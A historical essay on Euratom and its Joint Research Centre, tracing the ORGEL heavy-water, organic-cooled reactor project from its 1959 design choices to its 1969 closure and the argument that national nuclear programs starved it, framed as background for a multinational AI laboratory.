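# Euratom's Joint Reactor Research, Its Failure Against National Nuclear Programs, and the Lessons for a Multinational AI Laboratory

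## Euratom, its research center and the reactors it could choose from

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany ("the Six") founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) by a treaty of 25 March 1957. They signed the Common Market treaty in Rome on the same day, and both treaties came into force on 1 January 1958. Euratom was meant to create the conditions for a nuclear industry across the six countries. It had its own executive, the Commission, and laboratories, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), where engineers spent ten years on ORGEL, a heavy-water reactor intended as the Community's own design. The Community dropped ORGEL in 1969, before building a prototype. Through a joint laboratory, several states had tried to keep up with national programs in an expensive and fast-moving technology. A multinational AI laboratory, which several states would own or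 finance to train advanced AI models, would be attempting something similar.

### Suez and the target of 15 million kilowatts

Before the Second World War the Six imported 5 percent of their energy. By 1957 they imported nearly a quarter, mostly as oil from the Middle East, and the Suez crisis of late 1956 had just closed the canal through which much of that oil came. On 16 November 1956 the six foreign ministers asked three men how much atomic energy their countries could produce in the near future, and by what means. The three were Louis Armand, who ran the French railways, Franz Etzel, vice-president of the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, and Francesco Giordani, a former head of Italy's nuclear research committee.

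The "three wise men" answered in May 1957 with *A Target for Euratom* (Armand, Etzel and Giordani, 1957). They expected fuel imports to double in ten years and triple in twenty, and the yearly bill to rise from $2 billion to $4 billion by 1967. They proposed 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity by the end of 1967, enough to hold imports level from about 1963. This was two and a half times both the British program of the day and the total the Six had planned separately.

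Their cost figures were more cautious than the target. They estimated that nuclear electricity would cost 11 to 14 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, against 11 to 12 mills from a new station burning imported fuel, and that a nuclear station would cost about two and a half times as much to build. At 1957 prices, nuclear power would at best roughly match the cost of power from imported fuel. The argument for building reactors quickly rested on the expectation that imported fuel would become more expensive and less secure while reactors became cheaper.

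Oil instead became more plentiful and its price fell. In *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy*, Guzzetti (1995) calls the target entirely unrealistic and notes that British planners misread Suez in the same way. In Forum Memo's *An Exclusive Memo Interview with Euratom President Louis Armand* (1958), Armand conceded that the Six would probably miss the target because the governments had not yet considered it, some of them were short of money, France had found oil in the Sahara, and stations were costing more than planned. He still expected a delay of only a few years. In 1968 the Community had 17 nuclear stations with a combined capacity of 2.2 million kilowatts, about a seventh of the target and well under half of even the capacity in the separate national plans of 1957.

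Euratom also had political motives. France cared most about Euratom and Germany about the Common Market, and each made concessions on the other's project. *The failure of Euratom*, a short history from CVCE, a Luxembourg documentation center, says the Suez crisis made both sides more willing to compromise. Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, treats the United States as the third main party and concludes that the Common Market would probably have failed without an agreement on Euratom. France wanted help with its nuclear program, which was about a tenth the size of Britain's and a hundredth the size of the American one. French governments also kept open the option of building nuclear weapons, whereas West Germany had promised not to make any on its territory. Skogmar's interpretation is that, in the long run, Euratom did more to keep Germany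 a non-nuclear-weapon state than to integrate the nuclear industry.

### From industrial policy to research

In the spring of 1956, a committee under the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, drew up the first plan for Euratom, which was to build a nuclear industry. Many people then expected nuclear energy to transform production as steam had done. The negotiators also thought of the nuclear sector as a new field, free of the cartels that had obstructed the common market in coal and steel. Under the plan, the Community would build two plants to serve the whole industry, one to process spent fuel and one to make enriched uranium, which has a raised share of the easily split isotope uranium-235.

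The negotiators dropped the enrichment plant. The United States offered to sell enriched uranium, and Armand asked why Europe should spend large sums on a plant when it had no power stations to supply. A separate company with a wider membership built the fuel-processing plant at Mol in Belgium.

The wise men's report shifted the emphasis to energy policy. They believed nuclear power was already past the laboratory stage, and that the Six should start by buying American and British reactors or building them under license. In November 1958 Euratom and the American government agreed on a joint program to put American-type stations with a capacity of about one million kilowatts into operation, most of it by the end of 1963. But the Treaty contained no energy policy, and Euratom would not build or finance the stations itself. In the interview, Armand described Euratom as an intermediary offering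 its good offices.

Euratom had a much narrower role than the British Atomic Energy Authority, with which Guzzetti compares it. The Authority ran industrial, military and civil research, produced nuclear fuel and, together with the state electricity board, bought power stations. The French atomic energy commission (CEA) worked along similar lines. Euratom shared with the Authority only research, training and responsibility for supplying fissile material, and the governments never really let it exercise its supply role.

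By December 1961 the Community had 73 megawatts of nuclear capacity in service, according to Euratom's *Fifth General Report on the Activities of the Community* (1962). Oil was abundant, so there was no hurry to add more, and Euratom was left with research. This satisfied France and Germany, which had industrial programs of their own, but not the smaller countries, which had joined to get an industry. From 1962, under a new president, Pierre Chatenet, Euratom nonetheless concentrated almost entirely on research. Its modest industrial work consisted of helping to pay for seven national power stations in return for access to what their builders and operators learned.

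### Who decided and who paid

A research program could last at most five years and needed a unanimous vote of the Council, which had one minister from each government. The Commission, whose five members came from each country except Luxembourg, drafted the proposal. It first had to consult the Scientific and Technical Committee, twenty people from industry and science who served in a personal capacity and could only advise. ORGEL's director and deputy director, Leny and Orlowski (1971), write in *The ORGEL Project* that their project followed this route: the committee suggested the reactor, and the Council decided on it after a proposal from the Commission.

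Euratom had no revenue of its own, unlike the Coal and Steel Community, which levied a charge on producers. The governments paid for research in shares that the Treaty fixed:

| State | Share of the research budget |
|---|---|
| France | 30% |
| West Germany | 30% |
| Italy | 23% |
| Belgium | 9.9% |
| Netherlands | 6.9% |
| Luxembourg | 0.2% |

One government could therefore block a program when it came up for adoption. After adoption, the ministers reconsidered the funding every year, because the Council also had to approve an annual research budget.

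An annex to the Treaty set the budget for the first program, from 1958 to 1962, at 215 million units of account (u.a., each worth one US dollar). It assigned 66 million to the JRC's laboratories and equipment, 60 million to prototype reactors, 46.6 million to outside contracts, 34.4 million to a high-flux reactor, which tests materials under intense neutron bombardment, and 8 million to documentation and training. The budget was large for a new body but less than a quarter of what the six governments were investing in the same fields. Euratom was also slow to commit the money. It committed 0.45 million u.a. in 1958 and 2.76 million in 1959, and did not pass the 43 million a year that an even pace required until 1961, when it committed 70.65 million.

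Guzzetti puts the budget of the second program, for 1963 to 1967, at 425 million u.a. plus 20.5 million unspent from the first. Leny and Orlowski give 415 million in a footnote about red tape, but Guzzetti's figure is better supported. The European Community Information Service's press notice from the month of approval is titled *Euratom gets approval for new $425 million atomic research program* (1962). *Second research and training programme (Euratom)*, an entry in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, gives a total of 445.5 million including the carry-over, and the eighteen allocations in Guzzetti's list add up to 445 million.

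The program grew only a little after that. In 1964 the Commission asked for 50 million more to cover rising prices, and in 1965 the Council granted 5.5 million. A further change in 1967 brought the total to 455 million, including carry-over.

Of the program's eighteen headings, the Ispra center in Italy received 75 million u.a. and ORGEL, on which most of Ispra's laboratories worked, received 57 million. Together these were nearly 30 percent of the program's budget. Fast reactors received 73 million, fusion 31 million and high-temperature gas-cooled reactors 31 million. The rest went to the other three sites and to many smaller items, including ship propulsion, radioactive waste and the biology of radiation.

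The Commission could at most influence national research and could not stop a national project. According to CORDIS's summary of the Treaty, it could call on governments and firms to report their programs, and it could issue a reasoned opinion to discourage duplication or point to a neglected field. Its own program was supposed to complement the national ones, and the Commission repeatedly assured the governments that it meant to fill gaps and not to compete. Euratom's choice of research therefore depended partly on the research planned in Paris and Bonn.

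### Four sites and two kinds of contract

The Commission gave up an early idea of building one new European research center. Instead, it took over national laboratories or built on land next to them, and the host governments contributed about 30 million u.a. This saved time and money and spread the JRC over four countries.

| Site | Agreement with the host | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Ispra, Italy | Signed July 1959 | General-purpose center: ORGEL, a computing center, most basic sciences |
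| Karlsruhe, West Germany | In force December 1960 | Plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium |
| Geel, Belgium | Signed June 1961 | High-precision nuclear measurements |
| Petten, Netherlands | Signed July 1961 | General-purpose center around a high-flux reactor |

Ispra, near Lake Maggiore, was by far the largest. Italy's nuclear research committee was well on the way to completing it when the government agreed to hand it over to Euratom. Opponents in the Italian parliament complained that Italy was giving the center to the other five members and getting nothing in return. The committee's secretary general, Felice Ippolito, replied that a joint center was still partly Italian. The agreement was ratified on 19 July 1960, several months late, and the formal handover followed in March 1961.

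Nicolas Vichney, a reporter for *Le Monde*, went there that December and described a "Tower of Babel" in *Euratom's Joint Research Centre is working on plans for a new electricity-generating reactor* (Vichney, 1961). French was the main working language, and continentals who could not understand each other fell back on English. The director, who had previously run a research institute at Karlsruhe, told him that apart from language nobody noticed the mix of nationalities. The staff were irritated, however, by how little they could decide without Brussels.

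France had the strongest nuclear program of any Euratom member, but no French laboratory joined the JRC. The plan had been to transfer the research center at Grenoble, but the Commission dropped the idea after failing to reach an agreement with the French government. Guzzetti gives no specific reason for the failure, though the political setting suggests one. Charles de Gaulle, who had returned to power in mid-1958, held that only states were sovereign and set about limiting what the Communities could do. By 1961 his government was also obstructing Euratom's inspections of French atomic installations, arguing that they touched on defense secrets.

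The JRC had 1,466 scientific and technical staff in 1961, more than half of them at Ispra, and about 1,500 at the start of 1963. Under its second program, Euratom planned to have 2,530 by the end of 1967. Recruiting was hard even though Euratom paid well, because trained nuclear engineers were scarce everywhere in Europe and many thought a career in a national center was safer than one in a Community whose future was uncertain.

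Euratom called the work in these laboratories direct research. Between 1958 and 1967 it spent more than half of its research money, about 350 million u.a., on research by others, under two main kinds of contract. Under a research contract, Euratom paid a university, firm or institute for a piece of work. It signed 850 of these, many of them small, and spent 30 percent of the contract money on them, an average of a little over 120,000 u.a. each.

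Under a contract of association, Euratom became a partner in a national project. It paid part of the cost, 40 percent on average, and sent its own scientists and engineers to join the team. The Treaty did not explicitly provide for these contracts, and there were only 70 of them, but they accounted for the other 70 percent of the money, or about 3.5 million u.a. each. Through them Euratom took part in fusion research at the main French, Italian, German and Dutch laboratories, and from 1962 in Rapsodie, the experimental fast reactor that the CEA was to build at Cadarache. Guzzetti finds that in fusion Euratom really did coordinate the main national centers from the beginning.

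### How a reactor works, and why the fuel mattered politically

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, giving off heat and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If on average one neutron from each fission causes another fission, the reaction keeps going at a steady rate. This is hard to achieve with uranium as mined, because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235 and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting.

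Most reactors overcome this with a moderator, a material of light atoms that slows the neutrons through repeated collisions, because slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235. A coolant flows past the fuel and carries the heat away to make steam, and the rest of the station works like a coal-fired one.

Moderators also absorb some neutrons. Ordinary water absorbs so many that natural uranium cannot sustain a reaction in it, so the fuel must be enriched to a few percent uranium-235. Graphite absorbs far fewer, as does heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, in place of ordinary hydrogen. A reactor that uses either graphite or heavy water can run on natural uranium.

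Specialists at a United Nations conference in 1955 reckoned that about a hundred kinds of reactor were possible in theory. Ten years later five families mattered to Euratom:

| Family | Moderator | Coolant | Usual fuel | Position around 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water | Ordinary water | The same water | Slightly enriched uranium | Commercial, of American design |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural uranium | In service in Britain and France |
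| Heavy-water | Heavy water | Heavy water, gas, ordinary water or an organic liquid | Natural or slightly enriched uranium | In development, most advanced in Canada |
| High-temperature gas-cooled | Graphite | Helium | Enriched uranium, with thorium | Experimental |
| Fast breeder | None | Liquid sodium | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Experimental; the expected long-term future |

Western Europe could not enrich uranium for its power stations. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass, over many stages. Skogmar notes that the American enrichment plants used about 12 percent of the electricity generated in the United States in 1956. The technology was secret because the same process, carried further, yields material for bombs. In late 1954 the CEA asked Britain to help it build an enrichment plant. The British were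 interested but had to decline in February 1955 because the Americans objected.

A utility that bought a light-water reactor thus committed itself to American fuel, under American conditions on its use, until someone in Europe could enrich uranium. French planners would not accept this. Guzzetti attributes their choice of natural uranium almost entirely to the wish to stay politically and economically independent of the United States. The natural-uranium reactors also produced plutonium, which left France the option of building nuclear weapons.

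The wise men had looked at the same facts and were much less worried. They expected uranium from a European enrichment plant to cost two to three times the American price. The plant would also take years to build, and by then plutonium from Europe's first reactors might have replaced much of the enriched uranium. They thought dependence on American fuel would be temporary, whereas a late start in manufacturing might do permanent harm: "Scientific and technical knowledge can be borrowed; but industrial capacity one must create oneself." They were wrong about plutonium but closer to right about industry, since German firms that began with American designs were competing with American suppliers within about fifteen years.

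Natural uranium did not bring complete independence either. If the Community built many heavy-water reactors, it would have to make its own heavy water or, as Leny and Orlowski point out, buy that from the Americans too. Canada was willing to sell uranium ore, but only for peaceful purposes. Natural-uranium reactors are also expensive to build, though cheap to fuel, so a utility that wanted to avoid relying on American enrichment had to borrow more money at the start.

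Euratom helped bring American light-water power stations, which ran on enriched uranium, to Europe under the 1958 agreement, but it chose natural uranium for its own reactor. According to Vichney, its planners settled the rest of the design largely by elimination, passing over whatever France, Britain, Canada or the joint program with the United States was already developing. They ruled out graphite first, which left heavy water as the moderator, and then one coolant after another until only organic liquids remained.

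## The ORGEL reactor: design, results and closure

People who disagree about why ORGEL failed mostly agree about what its engineers built and found. Leny and Orlowski, who ran the project and believed the technology was sound, give the fullest account. But they are frank about what did not work, and other technical reports from Ispra support much of what they say.

### Why heavy water and an organic liquid

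The Commission explained its choice of reactor to the Council in a communication published in June 1959. Its five-year budget was about what France spent on nuclear energy in one year, so it could not pursue every promising design. It could get enriched uranium at an acceptable price only through the joint program with the United States, and France, Britain and Italy were already working on graphite reactors, so it chose heavy water.

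Engineers also thought heavy-water reactors could eventually produce cheaper electricity than graphite ones, because heavy water absorbs fewer neutrons, which lets natural uranium burn for longer. Leny and Orlowski consider the choice reasonable, but concede that, as far as they know, nobody had quantified the comparison.

Heavy water is less convenient as a coolant. A power station needs hot steam, and water stays liquid at high temperatures only under high pressure, which can force the very expensive heavy water out through any weak joint in the circuit. Engineers in several countries therefore proposed keeping the heavy water cool in a tank and running a different fluid past the fuel. They studied sodium, ordinary water, carbon dioxide and organic liquids, which are compounds of carbon and hydrogen like those in oil.

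In 1959 the CEA was designing a heavy-water reactor cooled by carbon dioxide, and Siemens was working on one cooled by pressurized heavy water for the West German government. Euratom first tried to get the member countries to work together on a single version, and an agreement with Canada would have let the Canadians join. When this failed, Euratom took up the organic-cooled version, which neither France nor Germany had chosen.

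The coolant was a mixture of terphenyls, molecules made of three linked benzene rings. It melts at about 80°C, so the operators would have had to preheat the pipes. But it stays liquid at around 400°C under less than 20 atmospheres, whereas a pressurized-water reactor runs at well over 100. The designers wanted the coolant to leave the reactor at close to 400°C, because hotter steam lets a turbine turn more of the heat into electricity. Any saving on construction was valuable in a natural-uranium reactor, so they also hoped to use aluminum and mild steel, with methods borrowed from the oil industry, and to spend less on shielding, since the coolant hardly becomes radioactive.

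Guéron and Leny (1962) also gave the political aim in *Euratom's Research Activities*, a paper for a nuclear congress in New York. Europe should be able to operate the reactor "without any outside help". The reactor would not need enriched uranium, though some versions might use it, and Europe could quickly build plants to make heavy water if necessary.

### The layout of the reactor

The clearest description of a complete ORGEL station comes from the end of the project. *Options for a 250 MWe ORGEL Prototype Plant* (Decressin, Lafontaine and colleagues, 1969) presents three designs for a station producing 250 megawatts of electricity (MWe), one of them fuelled with natural uranium.

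In that version, 424 vertical channels run through a tank holding 221 tonnes of heavy water at 50 to 80°C. Each channel contains six stacked fuel bundles of 18 thin rods each. The organic liquid enters at the top at 283°C, flows down past the rods and leaves at 360°C to boil ordinary water for the turbine. Each channel has two walls, with carbon dioxide between them as insulation. The inner wall, the pressure tube, holds the hot liquid, and the outer wall, the calandria tube, keeps out the cool heavy water.

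The outlet temperature in all three versions was between 355 and 365°C, about 40 degrees below the original goal. The stations would have turned about 30 percent of the heat into electricity. The pressure, 10 to 16 atmospheres, was as low as the designers had hoped.

Every part of the core absorbs neutrons, including the metal around the fuel, the tubes and the coolant. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium has few neutrons to spare, and the organic liquid absorbs more of them than heavy water does. The designers therefore needed dense fuel, thin metal and as little coolant as possible, and all of these had to withstand higher temperatures than most existing reactors reached. In 1959 no reactor had run with these materials under such conditions.

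### Why the team gave up uranium metal

At the beginning of 1960 the team chose uranium metal as its main fuel option and uranium carbide, a ceramic of uranium and carbon, as the alternative. Gas-graphite reactors already ran on uranium metal and reached a burn-up, the heat produced per tonne of fuel, of 3,000 to 4,000 megawatt-days. ORGEL needed about twice that burn-up, and each tonne had to give off its heat about four times as fast.

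Gas-graphite reactors used a magnesium alloy for cladding, the metal skin that seals the fuel off from the coolant. Magnesium was incompatible with the organic coolant, so ORGEL had to use aluminum, which forms brittle compounds with uranium. The team tried to separate the two with a thin layer of another metal. According to Guéron and Leny, protecting a rod for one year at 450°C took 70 microns of nickel, which absorbed too many neutrons. Vanadium was a better barrier, but it also absorbed neutrons and was difficult to apply.

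Uranium metal also swells as it burns. Leny and Orlowski give the example of a bundle of 19 metal pins. The designers had to pack the pins until they almost touched to limit the amount of coolant. If the fuel then swelled by 2 percent, the coolant passage shrank by 20 percent, as happens when the fuel fills about ten times as much of the channel's cross-section as the coolant. The coolant and the cladding then became too hot.

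The obvious remedy was to set the pins further apart, but the channel would then hold more liquid, which would absorb more neutrons. The designers could also add molybdenum to the uranium to reduce swelling. Adding 1 percent molybdenum lowered the reactivity, the surplus of neutrons beyond what the chain reaction needs, by nearly 1 percentage point. This was a large loss because the natural-uranium station of 1969 had only 2 to 3.8 percent available to keep the reaction going as its fuel burned. Removing the fuel before it swelled would have made electricity too expensive.

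Slightly enriched fuel would have made up the shortage of neutrons, but the designers had ruled it out in 1959. They could therefore hardly change one part of the core without redesigning the others, even though most of the parts were new and likely to need changing.

The team dropped uranium metal fuel in 1962 and used uranium carbide from then on. Carbide contains more uranium per cubic centimeter than the oxide fuel of light-water reactors and conducts heat much better. Water-cooled reactors could not use it because it reacts with water, but it does not react with ORGEL's organic coolant.

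In 1960 carbide was still a laboratory material. Over seven years Euratom's contractors, mainly the firm Nukem, learned to melt and cast it, and made nine tonnes. They estimated a price of about $30 a kilogram for thick pins from a factory making 100 tonnes a year. Early samples cracked under irradiation, but later ones did not, probably because the manufacturers took care not to leave stresses in the material.

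The team abandoned its first carbide bundle design because hardened coolant would have jammed the bundle in its channel, a problem unrelated to the carbide. The bundle had seven thick pins, which were cheaper to make than thin ones but fitted badly into a round tube. The designers filled the gaps with a graphite jacket to keep out the coolant, and left a narrow clearance around the jacket so that operators could pull the bundle out. Experience at Piqua, a small American reactor with an organic coolant, showed that a slow-moving layer of coolant, like the one in this clearance, hardens under radiation.

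### Cladding that worked and tubes that did not

The designers chose sintered aluminum powder (SAP), which is aluminum strengthened with fine particles of its own oxide, for the cladding and pressure tubes. A Swiss company had discovered how to make it about fifteen years earlier. Zirconium alloy was the usual choice, but it absorbed hydrogen in hot organic liquid and became brittle. At first the team had no alternative if SAP failed, which Leny and Orlowski describe as dangerous for the project.

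SAP worked as cladding. Early tubes blistered when kept hot for a long time, until manufacturers began heating the metal beforehand to drive out gas. The problem of welding the ends took longer to solve. SAP also remained less ductile than the engineers wanted. They tested 13 products in about thirty combinations, and nearly every gain in ductility came with a loss of strength. Carbide pins in SAP cladding nevertheless reached burn-ups of more than 15,000 megawatt-days per tonne, about four times what the gas-graphite reactors got from metal fuel.

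The pressure tubes had to meet more demanding requirements. They had to contain the hot liquid for twenty years without stretching, and their walls had to be thin so that they absorbed fewer neutrons. Each SAP tube was six meters long and nine centimeters across, a size nobody had systematically made before. The Italian company Montedison produced more than 350 of them and cut its reject rate from about half to less than a quarter.

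The tubes were still too weak, because the metal slowly stretched under a constant load. In a natural-uranium reactor with tube walls about three millimeters thick, the stress would have exceeded the highest level the engineers could safely allow. An American engineer had arrived at the same limit in 1957 from a handful of academic studies, and Euratom took eight years to confirm it.

By then, zirconium alloys were an alternative to SAP. Canadian researchers had found in 1962 and 1963 that improved versions absorbed much less hydrogen if the coolant contained a little water and almost no chlorine. In 1967 and 1968, zirconium alloy replaced SAP in ORGEL's pressure tubes, though SAP remained the better cladding for carbide fuel. Decressin and colleagues still used SAP tubes in their calculations, but noted that zirconium tubes would not change the main characteristics of their reactors.

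### Keeping the coolant clean and the reactor safe

When the project started, many engineers thought the coolant was almost ready for use. An American experimental reactor had run on it for a year. Then deposits began to build up on that reactor's hot surfaces, and research there, in Canada and at Ispra showed that impurities caused them. Over eight years the engineers tightened the purity requirement by a factor of about 10,000. They considered the problem solved because a Canadian test reactor had been running successfully on the purer coolant for four years.

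The liquid also broke down under heat and radiation, so a station would have to keep replacing it. Decressin and colleagues put the loss for their natural-uranium version at 127 kilograms an hour, which added 0.16 mills to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, or less than 3 percent. A reliable figure had taken years of tests inside reactors, because neutrons do about four times as much damage to the liquid as gamma rays. Leny and Orlowski calculate that correcting the first estimate was worth about as much to a single station over twenty years as the research had cost. They conclude that such research made sense only for a company or government that meant to build a series of ORGEL stations.

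Experiments in France, and later in ECO, a low-power reactor at Ispra, showed slightly more reactivity in fuel bundles cooled by the organic liquid than the formulas had predicted. This was welcome because the reactor had few neutrons to spare.

The designers worried most that one burst pressure tube might break the channels next to it, and so on across the core. *Consequences of the Rupture of a Pressure Tube* (Holtbecker, Montagnani and Verzeletti, 1970) describes tests of this in a full-size model of the ESSOR reactor's vessel. The researchers filled the model with ordinary water in place of heavy water and burst channels containing organic liquid at 420°C and 30 atmospheres. In the first series of tests they weakened only the pressure tube, and the calandria tube around it held every time, without permanent damage. In the second they weakened both tubes, and no neighboring channel broke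 or bent dangerously.

Losing the coolant was also dangerous because the liquid absorbs neutrons, so the chain reaction speeds up when it drains out. On the most pessimistic assumptions, this would happen within two or three tenths of a second, too fast for ordinary control rods. The team developed faster rods that used a neutron-absorbing liquid.

A large leak could form a cloud of vapor that might explode, and in a power station this risk would affect the cost of the containment building. Euratom had commissioned tests in a 100-cubic-meter chamber to see when the vapor would ignite and how far the pressure would rise, but they stopped when the project did, leaving the question open.

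### ESSOR, a reactor for testing parts of reactors

The team had known since October 1959 that it would need to test full-size fuel channels in a reactor. The best candidate among the Community's existing and planned reactors was at Mol in Belgium. Its holes were wide enough for an ORGEL channel, but less than 50 centimeters of the channel would have been exposed to the neutrons. The reactor's gamma rays alone would have heated the uranium as much as fission would in a working ORGEL.

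Euratom therefore built ESSOR at Ispra. An outer ring of highly enriched fuel supplied the neutrons. The zone inside the ring had twelve positions, surrounded by heavy water, for complete test channels that ran vertically through the whole vessel. Natural-uranium fuel in these channels would be exposed to almost the same conditions as in a power station, although ESSOR produced only 45 megawatts of heat, compared with the 777 megawatts that Decressin's natural-uranium station would have produced.

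Each test position could have its own type of tube, fuel and coolant. Euratom built three circuits that cooled channels with organic liquid. Two cooled one channel each and were used to try out new designs. The third could cool five to eight channels at once, for long tests of the designs that had done well. A storage pond and two shielded laboratories stood next to the reactor, and in one of the laboratories staff could take apart radioactive channels eight meters long.

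Some engineers had wanted to build a small complete reactor with organic cooling, which would have shown sooner whether the whole idea worked. The project's leaders thought this too risky in 1961, when they did not yet know which fuel or tubes to use. The Canadians had planned such a reactor but changed their minds in September 1961 and built one that more closely resembled ESSOR.

ESSOR suffered long delays. It sustained its first chain reaction on 19 March 1967 and reached full power on 19 June 1969, days before ORGEL ended.

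### The prototype and the return to enriched uranium

By 1965 the team had a workable natural-uranium design but had concluded that it was not good enough. Leny and Orlowski rate its performance as equal to or slightly better than that of other natural-uranium reactors, but a new reactor had to be clearly better than its rivals to attract buyers. The team began to study a version with slightly enriched fuel.

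The comparison by Decressin and colleagues shows how much this changed. All three of their stations have an output of 250 MWe and use carbide fuel:

| | Natural uranium | Enriched, for high performance | Enriched, for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of uranium-235 in the fuel | 0.71% | 1.14% | 1.14% |
| Number of channels | 424 | 220 | 216 |
| Heavy water, tonnes | 221 | 99 | 84 |
| Burn-up, megawatt-days per tonne | 6,900 | 14,900 | 13,200 |
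| Coolant area as a share of fuel area | 55% | 97% | 66% |
| When power rises, the chain reaction | Speeds up | Speeds up | Slows down |
| Cost of electricity, mills per kilowatt-hour | 5.95 | 4.92 | 5.03 |

Enrichment roughly halved the number of channels, more than halved the amount of heavy water and reduced the cost of electricity by 15 to 17 percent. It also let the designers adjust one part without upsetting the rest. In the high-performance version the coolant took up almost as much space as the fuel, so fuel swelling of 2 percent would have closed about a fiftieth of the coolant passage, compared with a fifth in the old metal bundle.

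Decressin and colleagues also observe that a natural-uranium ORGEL would perform about as well as CANDU, the heavy-water reactor Canada was already building. ORGEL's economic advantage over CANDU therefore depended on enriched fuel.

To find out what industry could offer, the Commission opened a competition in July 1967 for the design of a 250 MWe prototype. A serious design was expensive to prepare, and only the Council could promise that anyone would build it. The Commission therefore offered a premium, which the winner would keep if the prototype went no further. Only one group entered, led by GAAA of France, Interatom of Germany and Montedison of Italy, the firms that had designed ESSOR. The group delivered its design on 31 December 1968.

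The group chose fuel containing 1.28 percent uranium-235, partly for safety. An ORGEL reactor running on natural uranium is unstable, because a rise in power speeds up the chain reaction further. The group used less heavy water so that the organic liquid contributed more to slowing the neutrons. Losing some of the liquid would then speed up the reaction less. This core also wasted more neutrons, so it needed enriched fuel.

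Leny and Orlowski write that a 250 MWe prototype had to use enriched fuel because of its size. But Decressin and colleagues designed one of the same size for natural uranium, so the obstacle to natural uranium must have been cost and stability, not that the reactor could not run on it.

The change weakened the original argument for building ORGEL. Euratom had chosen heavy water so that Europe could run its reactors without American fuel, but the prototype would have needed enriched uranium at every refueling. France's enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, opened in 1967, served almost exclusively military purposes, according to Guzzetti. A utility that bought an ORGEL station would thus have depended on the United States for fuel, as it would with a light-water reactor, and would also have needed heavy water.

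An ORGEL reactor using uranium enriched to 1.28 percent would have depended somewhat less on the Americans than a light-water reactor, whose fuel needs much more enrichment. Decressin and colleagues also calculated that their enriched versions could run on natural uranium if operators added plutonium recovered from used fuel, but no one had yet fully tested that mixture.

Leny and Orlowski judge the design's price reasonable for a prototype of its size but not competitive with that of a large station of a proven type. A slightly bigger prototype, of 300 to 350 MWe, would have been noticeably cheaper to build per unit of output. The carbide fuel was expensive because no factory was making it in quantity, and no one would build one for a single reactor. The companies asked for more research and urged Euratom to start testing complete channels in ESSOR.

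### The closure

On 20 December 1968, eleven days before the design arrived, the Council of Ministers excluded the operation of ESSOR's organic circuits from the 1969 program. No one had yet decided to end ORGEL, and Ispra's laboratories were still preparing the channels and fuel for the tests.

Leny and Orlowski write that the Commission decided to stop ORGEL, whereas Guzzetti says that the Council abandoned it. Both bodies played a part. In June 1969 the Commission decided not to propose a prototype, so the Council never had to vote on one. On 30 June the Council restored the start-up of the organic circuits to the program for six months, but it gave no money for this and asked for other experiments to use the circuits. It thereby withheld tests that might have strengthened the case for a prototype. Leny and Orlowski treat that day as the end of the project.

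The Commission had concluded that a prototype made sense only as the first of a commercial series. It could not be sure that ORGEL stations would be reliably cheaper to run than the reactors already on sale.

Euratom had by then spent roughly 150 million u.a. on ORGEL over ten years. At the peak in 1965 and 1966, a little over 400 people at Ispra, about 35 percent of the center's staff, worked on it. They had found a fuel, a cladding and a coolant that worked, and American engineers had successfully run carbide fuel in SAP cladding in an organic-cooled test reactor in Canada. But Euratom had not operated a complete ORGEL channel in ESSOR. Leny and Orlowski still considered the reactor's technical potential good, and cite a senior Canadian official who said much the same in May 1969. Guzzetti, who had no stake in the project, thinks ORGEL was probably technically sound but that nobody could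 show it would be cheaper.

ESSOR went on running, and when it reached full power in June 1969, the only experimental circuit in use belonged to Cirene, an Italian design for a heavy-water reactor cooled by boiling ordinary water. Italy had decided a few years earlier to build a small 30 MWe demonstration station of that type. ESSOR suited Cirene well because the test positions could take channels with different coolants, as long as the moderator was heavy water.

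Guzzetti writes that Euratom handed ESSOR over to the Italian state as soon as it started up in 1967. At least the date seems wrong, because Leny and Orlowski describe a Euratom division operating the reactor after 1967, and the Council was still deciding in mid-1969 which experiments it should run.

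## The view that national programs starved the joint one

Members of the European Parliament blamed the six governments for Euratom's troubles years before ORGEL closed. Mario Pedini (1964), in *Débats du Parlement européen*, complained that ministers seemed to come to Council meetings to take home as much as they could of what should have been common property. Eduardo Battaglia (1966), in *Débats du Parlement européen sur la Communauté européenne de l'énergie atomique*, pointed out that France and West Germany were developing fast reactors in competition with each other. In October 1968 the Commission made much the same complaint to the Council, in a report that Guzzetti treats as Euratom's epitaph. The Commission wrote that governments had kept research money for their own industries, and that public bodies and electricity companies had placed their orders with national firms.

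On this view, Western Europe had enough money and engineers to develop a reactor, but governments kept most of both for their national programs. They also used their votes in the Council to limit the joint program, and ORGEL advanced too slowly to attract customers.

Pedini, Battaglia and the Commission all wanted stronger Community institutions, so they had a reason to blame the governments. Guzzetti, in a history the European Commission published a generation later, also concludes that national self-interest had driven out any community spirit by 1965.

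### What France and Germany wanted

From the start, the national programs were much larger than Euratom, whose first five-year research budget was about what France spent on nuclear energy in one year. According to CVCE's *Differences in nuclear policy*, France wanted the other members to share the cost of civil research so that it could concentrate on building a nuclear deterrent. De Gaulle ended a project for nuclear cooperation with Germany and Italy as soon as he took office in June 1958, and France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. That December, the French parliament passed a law to finance a nuclear strike force. CVCE's *Les causes de l'échec de l'Euratom* includes this law among the documents on Euratom's failure.

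Time's *France Trouble on Mount Olympus* reported that the strike force would cost $1.3 billion over five years and consist of 50 bombers, a handful of missiles and a nuclear-powered submarine. France's share of Euratom's first five-year research budget, which came from the same treasury, was 64.5 million u.a., about a twentieth as much.

West Germany objected to public control of the nuclear industry. According to CVCE (1997), it opposed public intervention in the supply of nuclear fuel and refused to pay Euratom's prices, which were well above world prices. Germany's large electricity companies preferred American partners, who could offer more advanced technology than the French.

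German industry also argued that a body using public funds had no right to develop power reactors. Leny and Orlowski think this was probably why the German government was always cool toward ORGEL and eventually opposed it. When Euratom presented ORGEL's results to companies from all six countries in October 1965, the Germans replied that the project would be far more credible if industry supported it.

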